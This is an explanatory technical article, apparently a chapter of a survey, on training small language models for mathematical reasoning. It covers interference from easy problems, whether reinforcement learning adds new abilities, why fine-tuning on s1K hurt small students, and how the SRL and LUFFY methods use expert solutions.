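Training on the hard problems alone raised pass@1 from 0.57% to 13.55% without any outside solutions. This worked because the student's starting success rate was slightly above zero. A student that solves a problem 0.57% of the time has a 48% chance of failing all 128 screening attempts, so the screening let many such problems through. With eight rollouts per problem, these scores imply a correct rollout on about ten of the 256 problems in the first pass, or somewhat fewer because training cut rollouts off at 16,000 tokens. That is enough for training to begin, whereas the student in the puzzle study had no correct rollouts to learn from.

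The hard-problem scores come from the problems the student trained on, so they partly measure how well it learned those particular problems. Its first-attempt accuracy on the two competitions rose by only one or two points. Some of the improvement did carry over to HMMT, where pass@16 rose from 53% to 64%.

### How easy problems can slow hard ones

In Qu and colleagues' experiment, adding easy problems to the training data lowered the scores on the hard ones. The run on the mixture was ahead early in training, but its pass@32 on the hard problems soon leveled off, while the run on hard problems alone kept improving. When the easy problems were replaced with even easier ones, which the student solved about 60% of the time, it solved even fewer hard problems.

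Qu and colleagues attribute this to ray interference, an effect that *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) described in reinforcement learning generally. It requires two conditions. Progress on one task must damage performance on another, as can happen when both depend on the same parameters. Learning on a task must also depend on how well the model already does it, as it does in on-policy training, where a model that rarely succeeds rarely gets a reward.

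Schaul and colleagues work this out for a model that answers two questions by choosing A or B. The right answer is A for the first question and B for the second. The model has a separate parameter for each question and a shared one that makes A more or less likely on both. If J₁ and J₂ are its success rates on the two questions, the first changes during training at the rate

dJ₁/dt = 2[J₁(1 − J₁)]² − J₁(1 − J₁) · J₂(1 − J₂)

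The first term is the model's gain on the first question from training on that question, and the second is its loss on the first question from training on the second. Suppose the model's success rate is 5% on the first question (J₁) and 50% on the second. The first term is then 0.0045 and the second is 0.0119, so the model gets worse at the first question while it quickly improves on the second. When its success rate on the second question reaches 99%, the loss almost disappears and the first question starts to recover. The recovery is slow because the first term shrinks with the square of J₁ at low success rates, and this produces a long plateau in overall performance.

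The plateau depends on both the shared parameter and on-policy learning. Without a shared parameter, training on one question doesn't interfere with learning the other. Supervised fine-tuning on the correct answers doesn't remove this interference, but the model learns from the right answer however rarely it would have chosen it, so progress on the weaker question isn't delayed. This is one reason to expect outside solutions to help with problems that a student rarely solves.

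To see the effect in a language model, Qu and colleagues trained their student on one hard problem, either alone or with an easy one. When it trained on the hard problem alone, the reward was often zero until the student happened to succeed once, after which it learned quickly. The added easy problem was either related or unrelated to the hard one, based on how similar the model's internal representations of the two texts were. The student found the two easy problems about equally difficult, but with the unrelated one added, it learned the hard problem much more slowly than when it trained on the hard problem alone.

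The effect of the related problem is less clear. According to the paper's text, it slightly speeds up training, but according to a figure caption, training with it takes many more steps than training on the hard problem alone. The demonstration also uses very few problems, and when learning can't start until a first lucky success, runs can differ greatly by chance.

Part of the damage in the larger mixtures may simply come from less training on the hard problems. With 1,000 easy problems added, the hard ones made up only about a fifth of the training set. If the runs were equally long, the student trained on each hard problem about a fifth as often as without the easy ones. This could explain why pass@1 on the hard problems fell from 8.22% with the smaller mixture to 2.24% with the larger one, while pass@16 hardly changed. It explains the early plateau less well, because with less training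 on the hard problems the student should still have kept improving, only more slowly.

### Why the two studies disagree

The most likely reason is that a puzzle with five branches and one with ten require the same procedure, whereas two competition problems may have little in common beyond algebra and the answer format. This is an inference, since neither study ran the other's test. It fits Schaul and colleagues' definition, in which two tasks interfere when their updates move the parameters in opposing directions and help each other when the updates agree. It also fits the puzzle mixtures that failed, where training on the easier puzzles rewarded a different procedure from the one the hard puzzles needed.

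The studies also differed in how well training on the hard problems alone worked. In the puzzle study it achieved nothing, so adding easier puzzles could not make the result worse. In the mathematics study it already worked to some extent, so adding easier problems could reduce the gains.

The studies disagree less on new problems. Prakash and Buvanesh tested their student on puzzles it had not seen in training, while Qu and colleagues mainly measured performance on the hard training problems. On AIME 2025, which the student had not trained on, adding easy problems raised accuracy from 49.58% to 57.19% with the smaller mixture and to 61.88% with the larger one. The easy problems evidently taught the student something useful for mathematics in general, but not what the 256 hard training problems required. The mixture is therefore the better choice for a developer who wants better results on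 typical competition problems, even though it does worse on the hardest training problems.

A more direct test would mix the ten-branch puzzles with easy puzzles of an unrelated kind, or train on families of mathematics problems that differ only in the number of steps. If easy problems help only when they share a procedure with the hard ones, training should fail in the first case and work in the second.

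### New abilities or more reliable old ones

When a student learns to solve a problem it used to fail, it may have gained a new ability, or training may have made a very rare success common. If reinforcement learning can only make rare successes more common, a student that has no chance of solving a problem needs outside help.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, made the best-known case that reinforcement learning only does the second. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning, allowing many attempts per problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of university-level quantitative problems, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than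 its trained version when both had 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, the original model could solve nearly every problem that the trained model could.

With so many attempts, some correct answers will be guesses. Yue and colleagues therefore read the original model's solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems it had solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25. They saw the same pattern in programming, where it is nearly impossible to pass all the tests by guessing. They also found that the original model assigned fairly high probability to the trained model's solutions, but they checked only two problems.

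For comparison, Yue and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions. It did better than the original model however many attempts each was given, so outside solutions seem to have widened the range of problems it could solve. The researchers left open whether much more reinforcement learning could do the same.

The main evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a small model to solve new problems comes from ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), a 2025 project that trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for much longer than was usual. ProRL reported that the model learned to solve problems that the starting model failed no matter how many attempts it had. The starting model had already learned from a stronger model's solutions, so the small model did not do this entirely without outside help.

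Longer training doesn't always keep improving accuracy. The MiniCPM RL Team used GRPO to train a model with 2 billion parameters, starting from a version that already wrote long chains of reasoning. Accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from about 61% to 74% in 150 steps, then stayed there for another 250. A revised recipe, JustRL II, matches the training problems to the student's level and adds a value model that scores individual tokens. It reached 81% by step 334. This is a large gain without new outside solutions, but the student could already solve more than half of the test problems before this training.

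### Evidence from 2026

To find out what training adds, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, ran Qwen3-4B-Base and its trained version side by side on 120 AIME problems. The original model wrote the solution, but wherever the trained model preferred a different next token, they used that token instead. Replacing only about 4% of tokens raised accuracy from 10.0% to 18.4%, compared with 19.3% for the trained model. Just making the original model begin with "Alright", as the trained model does, raised its accuracy to 13.2%.

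So the original model could do most of the reasoning once a few decisions had been made correctly, but it could not make those decisions well by itself. Using its own most likely token at the same positions gave only 14.7%, and a sampling method that favors its most likely solutions gave no consistent gain on AIME. Training had added something, though it was small compared with what the model could already do.

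Two studies looked for changes inside the network and came to different conclusions. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed OLMo-2-1B through reinforcement learning on GSM8K. Simple classifiers that used the model's activations to detect planted reasoning mistakes did no better at the end of training than at the start. The share of problems the model solved within 256 attempts rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. Bangera and Gupta conclude that the model already had the knowledge before training, but so few problems were unsolved at the start that results on GSM8K provide little evidence about problems beyond a model's reach.

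*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* found 13 activation patterns that had no measurable link to reasoning early in training but a clear one by the end. The paper interprets them as new abilities, but the model may only have learned to use existing patterns for a new purpose.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that Yue and colleagues' measure hides real gains. If a student solves a problem one time in eight, its pass@256 on that problem is already almost 100%. More training on it can't raise that number but can still make the student's solutions more alike, and the student may then solve fewer other problems. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH for 20 passes through the data, the last 15 passes raised average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks only from 37.3% to 37.7%,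 while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

They also tracked individual problems. Some that the original model had failed 256 times became solvable during training, but a larger number stopped being solvable, so the total number of solvable problems fell. A single new success is weak evidence of learning, because a model whose very low success rate on a problem hasn't changed could easily fail 256 times and then succeed once in the next 256. Chen and colleagues calculated that it takes at least five new successes to make chance an unlikely explanation.

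In another run, Chen and colleagues updated the model only on groups in which all eight attempts had failed, making each of those attempts less likely. Pass@256 rose above the original model's level on difficult benchmarks. The model may have learned to solve new problems from failures alone, but some of the gain may have come from making rare successes more common, because all-fail groups also include many problems that the model can already solve occasionally. If the model has a 90% chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts, it will still fail all eight training attempts 93% of the time.

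The full method gives the most weight to all-fail groups and ignores problems that the student solves in at least half of its attempts. On AIME 2025, it raised pass@256 from 53.3% to 63.3%, but the test has only 30 problems, so the number solved rose from 16 to 19. On the three larger benchmarks, pass@256 stayed within half a point of the original model's. Each result comes from a single run, so the evidence that training adds new abilities is modest. There is better evidence that training can improve first attempts without losing problems that the model could already solve.

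*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) reports that the losses occur mainly on problems the original model rarely solved. With few attempts per problem, training can settle on a wrong approach before a correct solution appears, which makes the correct solution even rarer. A student that rarely succeeds has many such problems, so it could lose the most. The paper proposes a way to protect these rare solutions, but notes that the method does not find any that the original model lacked.

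## Copying expert solutions before reinforcement learning

If a student can't find correct solutions by itself, the developer can collect solutions from a stronger model, train the student to reproduce them with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and then start reinforcement learning. The copying stage is meant to raise the success rate enough for groups of rollouts to include correct solutions. Some of the best small mathematics models were trained this way. But on one well-known set of hard problems with long solutions, copying left small students worse than before, and reinforcement learning did not make up the loss.

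### A thousand hard problems

The set, s1K, has 1,000 difficult questions with long worked solutions by Gemini Thinking Experimental, a Google model that writes out its reasoning. A second version, s1K-1.1, has wordier solutions by DeepSeek-R1. SFT on this data had already improved models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. In *BREAD*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried it on much smaller "Instruct" models, which had already been trained to follow instructions. The table gives percentage scores before and after SFT.

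| Student | Test | Before SFT | After s1K | After s1K-1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | MATH | 49.4 | 42.6 | 40.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | GPQA | 25.8 | 17.7 | 12.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | MATH | 62.4 | 61.6 | 63.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | GPQA | 36.9 | 24.7 | 28.8 |

GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions with four options each, so random guessing scores 25%. The smaller student was at chance before SFT and had almost no science knowledge to lose. After SFT it scored 12.1%, far below chance. Forgetting some science would still leave it guessing right about a quarter of the time, so many of the student's outputs probably contained no usable answer. It may have run out of tokens partway through a long solution, or failed to state its choice in the form the checker expected. Either failure would be easier to fix than lost knowledge.

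The 3-billion-parameter student kept its mathematical ability but did worse in science. This looks like damage outside the area of training, which *Scalpel vs. Hammer* (2025) also found when it compared SFT with GRPO. SFT changed the model's parameters more than GRPO did, including some in the middle layers, and the paper suggests that these changes caused the losses. A test of this explanation, freezing parts of the model during training, improved results on the hardest GPQA questions but worsened them on other tests, so the cause remains uncertain. *SRFT* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar contrast in the models' outputs, where SFT shifts probabilities broadly and reinforcement learning adjusts them selectively.

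A larger student also got worse, this time in mathematics. In *Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, Deng, Hsu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on s1K-1.1 in several ways. They tested it on Minerva, two years of AIME, and 40 problems from the 2023 American Mathematics Competitions (AMC), which are easier than AIME. Their published average includes two scores for each competition: the mean of 32 sampled attempts per question, and the result of a single attempt with greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token.

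Single attempts on so few questions are noisy. The student that copied DeepSeek-R1's full reasoning scored 40.0% on AMC with greedy decoding and 26.8% over 32 samples. The student that copied only the final write-ups scored 27.5% and 36.2%, so the two measures rank the students in opposite orders. The last column of the table leaves out the greedy competition scores and averages the remaining four.

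| Training on s1K-1.1 | Published average | Without greedy competition scores |
|---|---|---|
| none | 24.6 | 25.6 |
| SFT on the full reasoning | 16.6 | 14.1 |
| SFT on the final write-ups | 16.3 | 19.2 |
| SFT on the write-ups, then reinforcement learning | 17.4 | 19.3 |
| reinforcement learning alone | 24.5 | 26.1 |

Both kinds of SFT lowered the student's scores by several points on both measures. On the steadier measure, training on the long reasoning did nearly twice as much damage as training on the short write-ups, although the two look equally harmful in the published averages. Reinforcement learning after SFT recovered very little of the loss, and the student ended well below the untrained model.

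### Long solutions and small students

Length could explain part of the damage. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) tested this by training ten student models on the same 7,500 MATH problems with different solutions. The long solutions came from QwQ-32B-Preview, which tries different approaches, rechecks its steps and backtracks. The short ones came from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary instruction-tuned model of the same size. A separate comparison used solutions from a large teacher, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, and a small one, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The scores are averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

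| Student | Long solutions | Short solutions | Large teacher | Small teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.2 | 54.3 | 52.9 | 49.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15.8 | 19.5 | 16.5 | 18.5 |
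| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.5 | 33.1 | 32.8 | 31.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.2 | 31.5 | 25.6 | 25.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 58.2 | 54.3 | 57.6 | 53.3 |

In both model families, students up to 3 billion parameters did better with short solutions, and students from 7 billion up did better with long ones. The most convincing part of the result is that this switch happened at about the same size in both families. The table only compares the two kinds of solution with each other, so it doesn't show whether training on either kind improved on the untrained student.

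The effect of the teacher's size is less certain. Two of the smallest students did slightly worse with the 72-billion-parameter teacher than with the 3-billion one, and Qwen2.5-0.5B did 3.5 points worse. But the 1.5-billion student did better with short solutions from a 32-billion teacher than with either of those teachers. The 3-billion student scored 43.4 with the 32-billion teacher and 39.7 with the 72-billion one, though both teachers come from the same family of ordinary instruction models. More than half of that difference comes from AIME, where the scores differ by three questions out of 30. Gaps of a point or two in the table could easily be noise.

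Li and colleagues also trained the two 3-billion-parameter students on long solutions from a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The Qwen student averaged 33.5, ten points lower than with short solutions. Its score barely changed on the grade-school problems of GSM8K (81.2%, against 82.0% with short solutions), but fell from 26.4% to 15.7% on the olympiad-level problems of OlympiadBench. Perhaps a student can manage a long-winded style when a problem needs little reasoning, but makes more mistakes when it needs a lot. The Llama student, however, averaged 33.3 with the same long solutions, no worse than with short ones, so the student's size alone doesn't explain the harm.

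Prior knowledge also seems to matter. Long solutions put the math-specialized Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct at much less of a disadvantage than the general model of the same size. Small models had more trouble if they had not yet been trained to follow instructions. Li and colleagues also found that the tokens that moved furthest in the student's ranking of likely next tokens after training were mostly stylistic, such as "wait", "But" and "Let". A student can quickly learn to write "wait", but then finding a mistake in its work takes mathematical skill that a small model may lack. That would fit Verma's web-search example from earlier, in which a model copied the expert's format but not its persistence.

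A mixture of solutions worked better than one kind alone. With one long solution for every four short ones, Qwen2.5-3B scored 45.9, compared with 43.4 for short solutions only. Mixing the large and small teachers' solutions in the same proportion gave 45.8. The Llama student also improved, from 33.1 to 35.1, with the long and short mixture. The gains are probably somewhat smaller than they look, because Li and colleagues compared several proportions and this one had the best average performance. Still, the results suggest that developers need not exclude long solutions entirely when training a small student.

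### Steps the student cannot take

Another explanation, from Zhang and colleagues, is that the expert's steps may be too large. A deeper network can do more work internally before it writes each token, so it may leave out reasoning that a smaller student would have to write down to reach the same conclusion.

They make this precise with a simple model in which the student has to get from position 0 to position K on a line. The student can move only one position at a time, and before training it goes left or right with equal probability. The expert covers the same distance in jumps of two or more. Since the student can't make any of those jumps, SFT on the expert's path has no effect on it. During reinforcement learning, the student then still has to reach K by wandering, which typically takes about K² moves.

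If K is 100 and an attempt may last 400 moves, fewer than one attempt in 100,000 reaches the goal. The student could learn to reach it in 100 moves by always moving right, but neither training stage gives it a usable example. Zhang and colleagues prove that the two stages together leave the student unchanged with high probability, unless the limit on moves grows with K² or the number of attempts grows exponentially with K² divided by that limit.

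The model explains why copying might fail to help, but not why it made real students worse. The student in the model ignores any step it can't take, whereas SFT raises the probability of every token in the solution, including those a real student has no way of deriving. A student that learns to write such tokens is learning to state conclusions it hasn't derived.

Large steps and excessive length conflict somewhat as explanations. A longer solution usually spells out more, so its steps should be smaller. If step size were the main obstacle, small students should do better with long solutions, but Li and colleagues found that they do worse. Either length causes difficulties of its own, or long solutions also contain large steps among the checking and second thoughts. Neither study measured step size in real solutions, so the question is open.

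The small number of examples adds to both difficulties. Because the student sees the same 1,000 solutions in every pass, it can lower its training loss by memorizing phrases and intermediate results that don't help on new problems. Deng and colleagues blame this kind of overfitting for their low SFT scores. They trained for up to 30 passes and kept the checkpoint that did best on 60 held-out questions, not necessarily the last one.

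### Why reinforcement learning did not repair the damage

Deng and colleagues used the same hard problems for SFT and reinforcement learning. The student solved few of them before SFT and presumably even fewer after it, since its accuracy over 32 samples on AMC, which is much easier, fell from 49.3% to 36.2%. It would therefore have had more all-fail groups in reinforcement learning than a student that skipped SFT, and the dynamic sampling used in training doesn't help with problems a student always fails.

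The reinforcement learning updates were also small. The learning rate was one tenth of the SFT stage's, and the token-replacement experiment in the previous section showed that the method tends to change few of the student's choices. Such changes can improve a student that already reasons well, but they are unlikely to undo a general shift in how it writes.

However, reinforcement learning did little for the undamaged student either. Its published average went from 24.6 to 24.5, or from 25.6 to 26.1 without the greedy scores. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence about the value of 1,000 very hard problems as training material than about what reinforcement learning can repair. Training on problems of moderate difficulty might have restored much of the lost accuracy, but the experiments did not test this.

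### Imitation on a larger scale

DeepSeek's small models are the main evidence for copying expert solutions. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it also fine-tuned smaller open models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on about 800,000 samples curated with R1. It used SFT alone, without reinforcement learning. The smallest model, trained from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, scored 28.9% on AIME 2024 and 83.9% on MATH-500. This shows that a model of this size can learn from long solutions, although, as Zhang and colleagues point out, it did much worse than the larger ones.

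DeepSeek also compared copying with reinforcement learning. It trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps, without any of R1's solutions, and the model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024. The same starting model scored 72.6% after SFT on R1's solutions. Given a teacher as good as R1, copying took less compute and worked better, but DeepSeek had used large-scale reinforcement learning to make that teacher. The student could also learn a good deal by itself, so the comparison doesn't test the case in which correct rollouts are almost absent.

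Reinforcement learning has worked on students that first learned by this kind of copying. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Small LLMs*, Dang and Ngo (2025) trained DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student on 7,000 problems in a day, using four GPUs, for $42. The student's AMC accuracy rose from 63% to 80%, and its AIME 2024 accuracy reached 46.7%. *Tina* (2025) started from the same student and trained only a small set of added parameters. Its best model scored 43.3% on AIME 2024 and cost about $9 to train and test. ProRL, the long training run described in the previous section, also started from this student.

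The two AIME results are 14 and 13 correct answers out of 30, so the difference is not meaningful, and each is the best result from several runs or checkpoints. Dang and Ngo also found that accuracy fell again when training went on too long with a tight limit on solution length. But the rise on AMC is large, and several groups independently improved the same student.

Copying followed by reinforcement learning succeeded in one case and failed in the other. The most obvious difference is that DeepSeek's students learned from about 800 times as many samples as s1K contains. With so many different problems, memorizing particular solutions helps little, and the student sees each kind of step in many settings. DeepSeek's samples also covered a wide range of difficulty, whereas s1K's were chosen to be hard.

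The students' prior training also differed. DeepSeek's smallest student began as a mathematics model, and Li and colleagues found that such models handle long solutions better. The students that s1K harmed were general models that had already learned their own, shorter way of solving problems. A thousand examples may be enough to disrupt that method but too few to teach a new one. If so, accuracy would fall at first and recover only with far more data. *Scalpel vs. Hammer* similarly describes SFT as replacing old skills with new ones.

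This account is plausible but untested, because amount, difficulty and prior training all changed together. A clean test would train one student on 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 800,000 solutions from the same teacher, then repeat the series with shorter solutions. Length can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek's samples also included many long solutions.

Before reinforcement learning began, copying had also ended the shortage of correct rollouts for DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student, at least on problems as difficult as AMC's. The student scored 63% on AMC, so it would produce plenty of informative groups on such problems. A developer can check whether copying has had this effect by sampling some rollouts on the training problems before and after SFT, which takes little compute. If the success rate has fallen, SFT has made the shortage worse, and reinforcement learning will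 start from a poorer position than it would have from the original model.

### Rewarding steps that resemble the expert's

Deng and colleagues designed Supervised Reinforcement Learning (SRL) for cases where only 1,000 or so expert solutions are available and the student should not have to copy them word for word. The student writes its own reasoning, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, but the reward depends on how closely its next step resembles the expert's, so it can earn partial credit on problems it never solves.

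To prepare the training data, Deng and colleagues first split each expert solution into steps. For mathematics, they had another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rewrite the solutions as numbered steps with short titles, and discarded any that failed a format check. A solution with N steps yields N − 1 training prompts. The prompt for step k contains the problem and the expert's first k − 1 steps, and the target is step k alone. The last step, which usually contains the answer, is never a target.

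The student responds by thinking for as long as it likes inside a marked section and then writing one step. A program ignores the thinking and compares the step with the expert's by the formula

R = 2M / T

Here T is the combined length of the two texts, and M is the total length of the matching parts. To compute M, the program finds the longest stretch the two texts share, then repeats the search to the left and right of it. Identical steps score 1, and steps with nothing in common score 0. A response that breaks the required format gets −1.

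For example, suppose the problem is to solve 3x = 12 and the expert's next step is "x = 4", which is five characters long with its spaces. Four attempts by the student, compared character by character, would get these rewards:

| Student's step | Matching characters, M | Total length, T | Reward | Reward minus group average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 4 | 5 | 10 | 1.0 | +0.4 |
| x = 5 | 4 | 10 | 0.8 | +0.2 |
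| 4 = x | 3 | 10 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 12/3 | 0 | 9 | 0 | −0.6 |

GRPO turns these rewards into advantages in the usual way, which gives the group a learning signal without checking a final answer. Every token in a response, including those in the reasoning, gets the same advantage, so training favors reasoning that tends to come before a step like the expert's.

The example also shows that the reward measures resemblance to the expert's text, which is only a stand-in for correctness. The wrong step "x = 5" gets a positive advantage, while "4 = x" gets none and "12/3", which equals 4, gets a large negative one. In a longer step, one wrong digit would lower the reward even less. The reward can still be useful on average, because a student is more likely to produce the expert's expressions if it has worked out what they should be. Ordinary reinforcement learning afterwards, with rewards for correct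 answers, can correct some of the bad habits that rewarding resemblance encourages.

The prompts make the task much easier than solving the whole problem. They give the student the expert's correct work up to the current step, and Deng and colleagues found that also supplying the title of the next step improved results. When tested, the student has to choose the next step itself and continue from its own earlier steps, including any mistakes. Because the student produces both the thinking and the scored step during training, SRL reduces the mismatch that SFT creates between training and testing, but doesn't eliminate it.

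### How much SRL improved the student

Deng and colleagues used SRL to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same s1K-1.1 data that had made it worse under SFT. The table gives the results on the same tests as before.

| Training on s1K-1.1 | Published average | Without greedy competition scores |
|---|---|---|
| none | 24.6 | 25.6 |
| reinforcement learning alone | 24.5 | 26.1 |
| similarity reward on the whole solution | 25.9 | 26.3 |
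| SRL without filtering | 24.7 | 25.1 |
| SRL | 27.6 | 27.1 |
| SRL, then reinforcement learning | 28.3 | 27.6 |

The paper reports an average of 27.6 for SRL, but the seven scores printed beside it average 26.9. The other averages match their scores. SRL's gain over the untrained student is therefore 2.3 points, not the reported 3.0.

Three AIME questions account for 1.4 points of SRL's 2.3-point gain. In greedy scoring, where each AIME question is worth 3.3 points, SRL answered one more question correctly on AIME 2024 and two more on AIME 2025. Without the greedy competition scores, SRL gains about 1.5 points, and SRL followed by reinforcement learning gains about two. Over 32 samples, the AIME 2024 score rose from 10.5% to 13.2%, while the AIME 2025 score fell from 7.5% to 7.1%.

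A smaller student, with 3 billion parameters, gained by a similar amount. Its average rose from 16.4 to 19.5 with SRL followed by reinforcement learning, and to 17.7 with reinforcement learning alone. The combination adds a stage of training, so some of its 1.8-point lead could come from the extra training rather than from SRL specifically.

The comparison with SFT is much clearer. The student's score fell by around eight points when it copied the expert solutions through SFT, whether it copied the full reasoning or the final write-ups, but did not fall when it used the same solutions through SRL. This is strong evidence that the damage came from the way SFT used the solutions. A developer with a small set of hard expert solutions can be fairly confident that SRL is safer than SFT, but less confident that it will produce a large improvement.

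Filtering was essential to the gain. SRL normally discards groups whose eight rewards are nearly equal, which adapts dynamic sampling to rewards that can take any value between 0 and 1. When Deng and colleagues kept these groups, the average was 24.7, almost the same as with no training. Splitting the solution into steps also seems to help. When the student wrote a complete solution and the program compared it with the expert's, the average rose only to 25.9. However, a few questions could easily account for this one-point difference from SRL.

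SRL did not make the student's solutions noticeably longer, so the gain doesn't come from extra computation at test time. Deng and colleagues attribute the gain to better planning, and give examples in which the trained student outlines its steps, pauses to reconsider, or checks its answer at the end. The examples don't show how often these behaviors occur or whether they explain the higher scores.

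The programming results are better evidence that SRL can produce a substantial gain. The student was Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, and the expert solutions were 5,000 sessions in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet had fixed software bugs. Each command Claude issued counted as a step, which gave about 134,000 training examples. The test was SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs from open-source projects. When told which files to change, the student fixed 14.8% of the bugs after SRL, compared with 5.8% before. When it also had to find the files, it fixed 8.6%, up from 3.2%.

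With 500 tasks, an increase from 29 fixes to 74 is far too large to be luck. Comparing texts may suit this kind of work better than it suits mathematics, since commands have to follow a strict syntax and there are fewer harmless ways to rephrase them. It is unclear from the experiment how SRL compares with SFT here. The comparison model, SWE-Gym-7B, was trained with SFT from the same starting model and fixed 8.4% and 4.2% of tasks in the two tests, but its training data was different and older. SFT on the same 5,000 sessions would have been a fairer comparison.

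Deng and colleagues note that SRL also needs a student that can already follow instructions well enough to produce a single step in the right format, and that can manage the steps often enough to earn good rewards. If all eight attempts at a step are about equally unlike the expert's, their rewards are nearly the same, and the filter discards the group as it would discard eight wrong answers.

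## Adding complete expert solutions to the model's own attempts

Expert solutions can also go directly into reinforcement learning, as extra attempts in the student's groups. If all the student's own attempts fail, the group still contains one correct solution, so the advantages are no longer zero. Yan, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance*. Their method, LUFFY, groups one DeepSeek-R1 solution with seven of the student's own attempts. They trained on about 45,000 mathematics problems, each with a DeepSeek-R1 solution that had passed an answer checker and was at most 8,192 tokens long.

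LUFFY did better than ordinary reinforcement learning in the original experiments. In a corrected comparison from 2026, however, training the model to copy the same expert solutions before starting reinforcement learning worked much better than LUFFY.

### How the expert solution changes a group

The group average includes the expert solution's reward of 1 along with the student's rewards. LUFFY follows Dr. GRPO in not dividing by the standard deviation. If all seven of the student's rollouts fail, the average is 1/8 = 0.125, so the expert solution gets an advantage of 1 − 0.125 = +0.875 and each failure gets −0.125.

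| Correct student rollouts, out of 7 | Group average | Advantage of the expert solution | Advantage of each wrong rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.125 | +0.875 | −0.125 |
| 1 | 0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| 3 | 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 6 | 0.875 | +0.125 | −0.875 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | – |

A correct rollout by the student gets the same advantage as the expert solution. If one of the student's seven rollouts is correct, the expert solution accounts for half of the positive advantage in the group, and if three are correct, it accounts for a quarter. If all seven are correct, the expert solution has no effect. Using the group average therefore reduces imitation on each problem as the student solves it more often, so nobody has to decide in advance which problems are too hard for the student.

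The expert solution also gives the seven failures a negative advantage, so training makes them slightly less likely, correct steps included.

### Weighting text the student did not write

LUFFY extends GRPO's probability ratio to the expert solution by dividing the student's probability for each token by the teacher's. If the teacher gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the student gives it 0.01, the ratio is 0.02, so the token gets a fiftieth of the weight it would have without the ratio. The ratio is meant to make the teacher's text stand in for text the student might have sampled, so it gives little weight to anything the student would hardly ever write.

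In practice, Yan and colleagues set the teacher's probability to 1 for every token. This lets them use ready-made solutions without running the teacher again, even though DeepSeek-R1 and the student divide text into tokens differently. The ratio is then just the student's own probability for the token. Since the teacher's true probability is at most 1, the shortcut never raises the ratio, and it lowers it most where the teacher gave the token a low probability.

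Yan and colleagues prove that training with such ratios converges, but the proof assumes that the ratios stay between fixed bounds. The guarantee weakens as the lower bound approaches zero, and many of the expert's tokens will have ratios near zero. The proof also does not show how good the student is when training converges.

LUFFY doesn't clip the expert's tokens because, according to Yan and colleagues, the limits would be lopsided when the ratio is a plain probability. Under the standard clipping rule, leaving out the clip should make no difference, because the expert solution never has a negative advantage, and for a positive advantage the clip acts only when the ratio rises above about 1.2. A probability cannot exceed 1.

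### Tokens the student finds unlikely

Plain mixing multiplies the SFT update for each token by the student's probability of that token, π, so a token with a probability of 0.01 gets only a hundredth of the update. These unlikely tokens may matter most, because they are where the expert does something the student would not have done.

Yan and colleagues saw this effect when they trained with plain mixing. The student quickly reinforced the expert's tokens that it already gave high probability, but did little to reinforce the rest. Its entropy fell faster than under ordinary reinforcement learning. Its scores rose quickly at first, then leveled off at about the same final scores as ordinary reinforcement learning.

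Their remedy is to replace the ratio x with

f(x) = x / (x + 0.1)

This function rises steeply near zero and flattens towards 1. The size of the update depends on the function's slope, so the weight on a token's log-probability changes from π to 0.1π / (π + 0.1)². The table compares the two weights before they are multiplied by the advantage.

| Student's probability for the token | SFT | Plain mixing | With reweighting |
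|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.010 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.083 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.14 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |

Reweighting increases the weight of tokens with a probability below about 0.22 and decreases it for the others. As a result, a token at 0.01 has nearly the same weight as one at 0.9. The likelier token also has less room to rise, which shrinks its update further. When both the weight and the room to rise are counted, plain mixing gives the token at 0.9 an update about nine times as large as the one at 0.01, and reweighting reverses that ratio.

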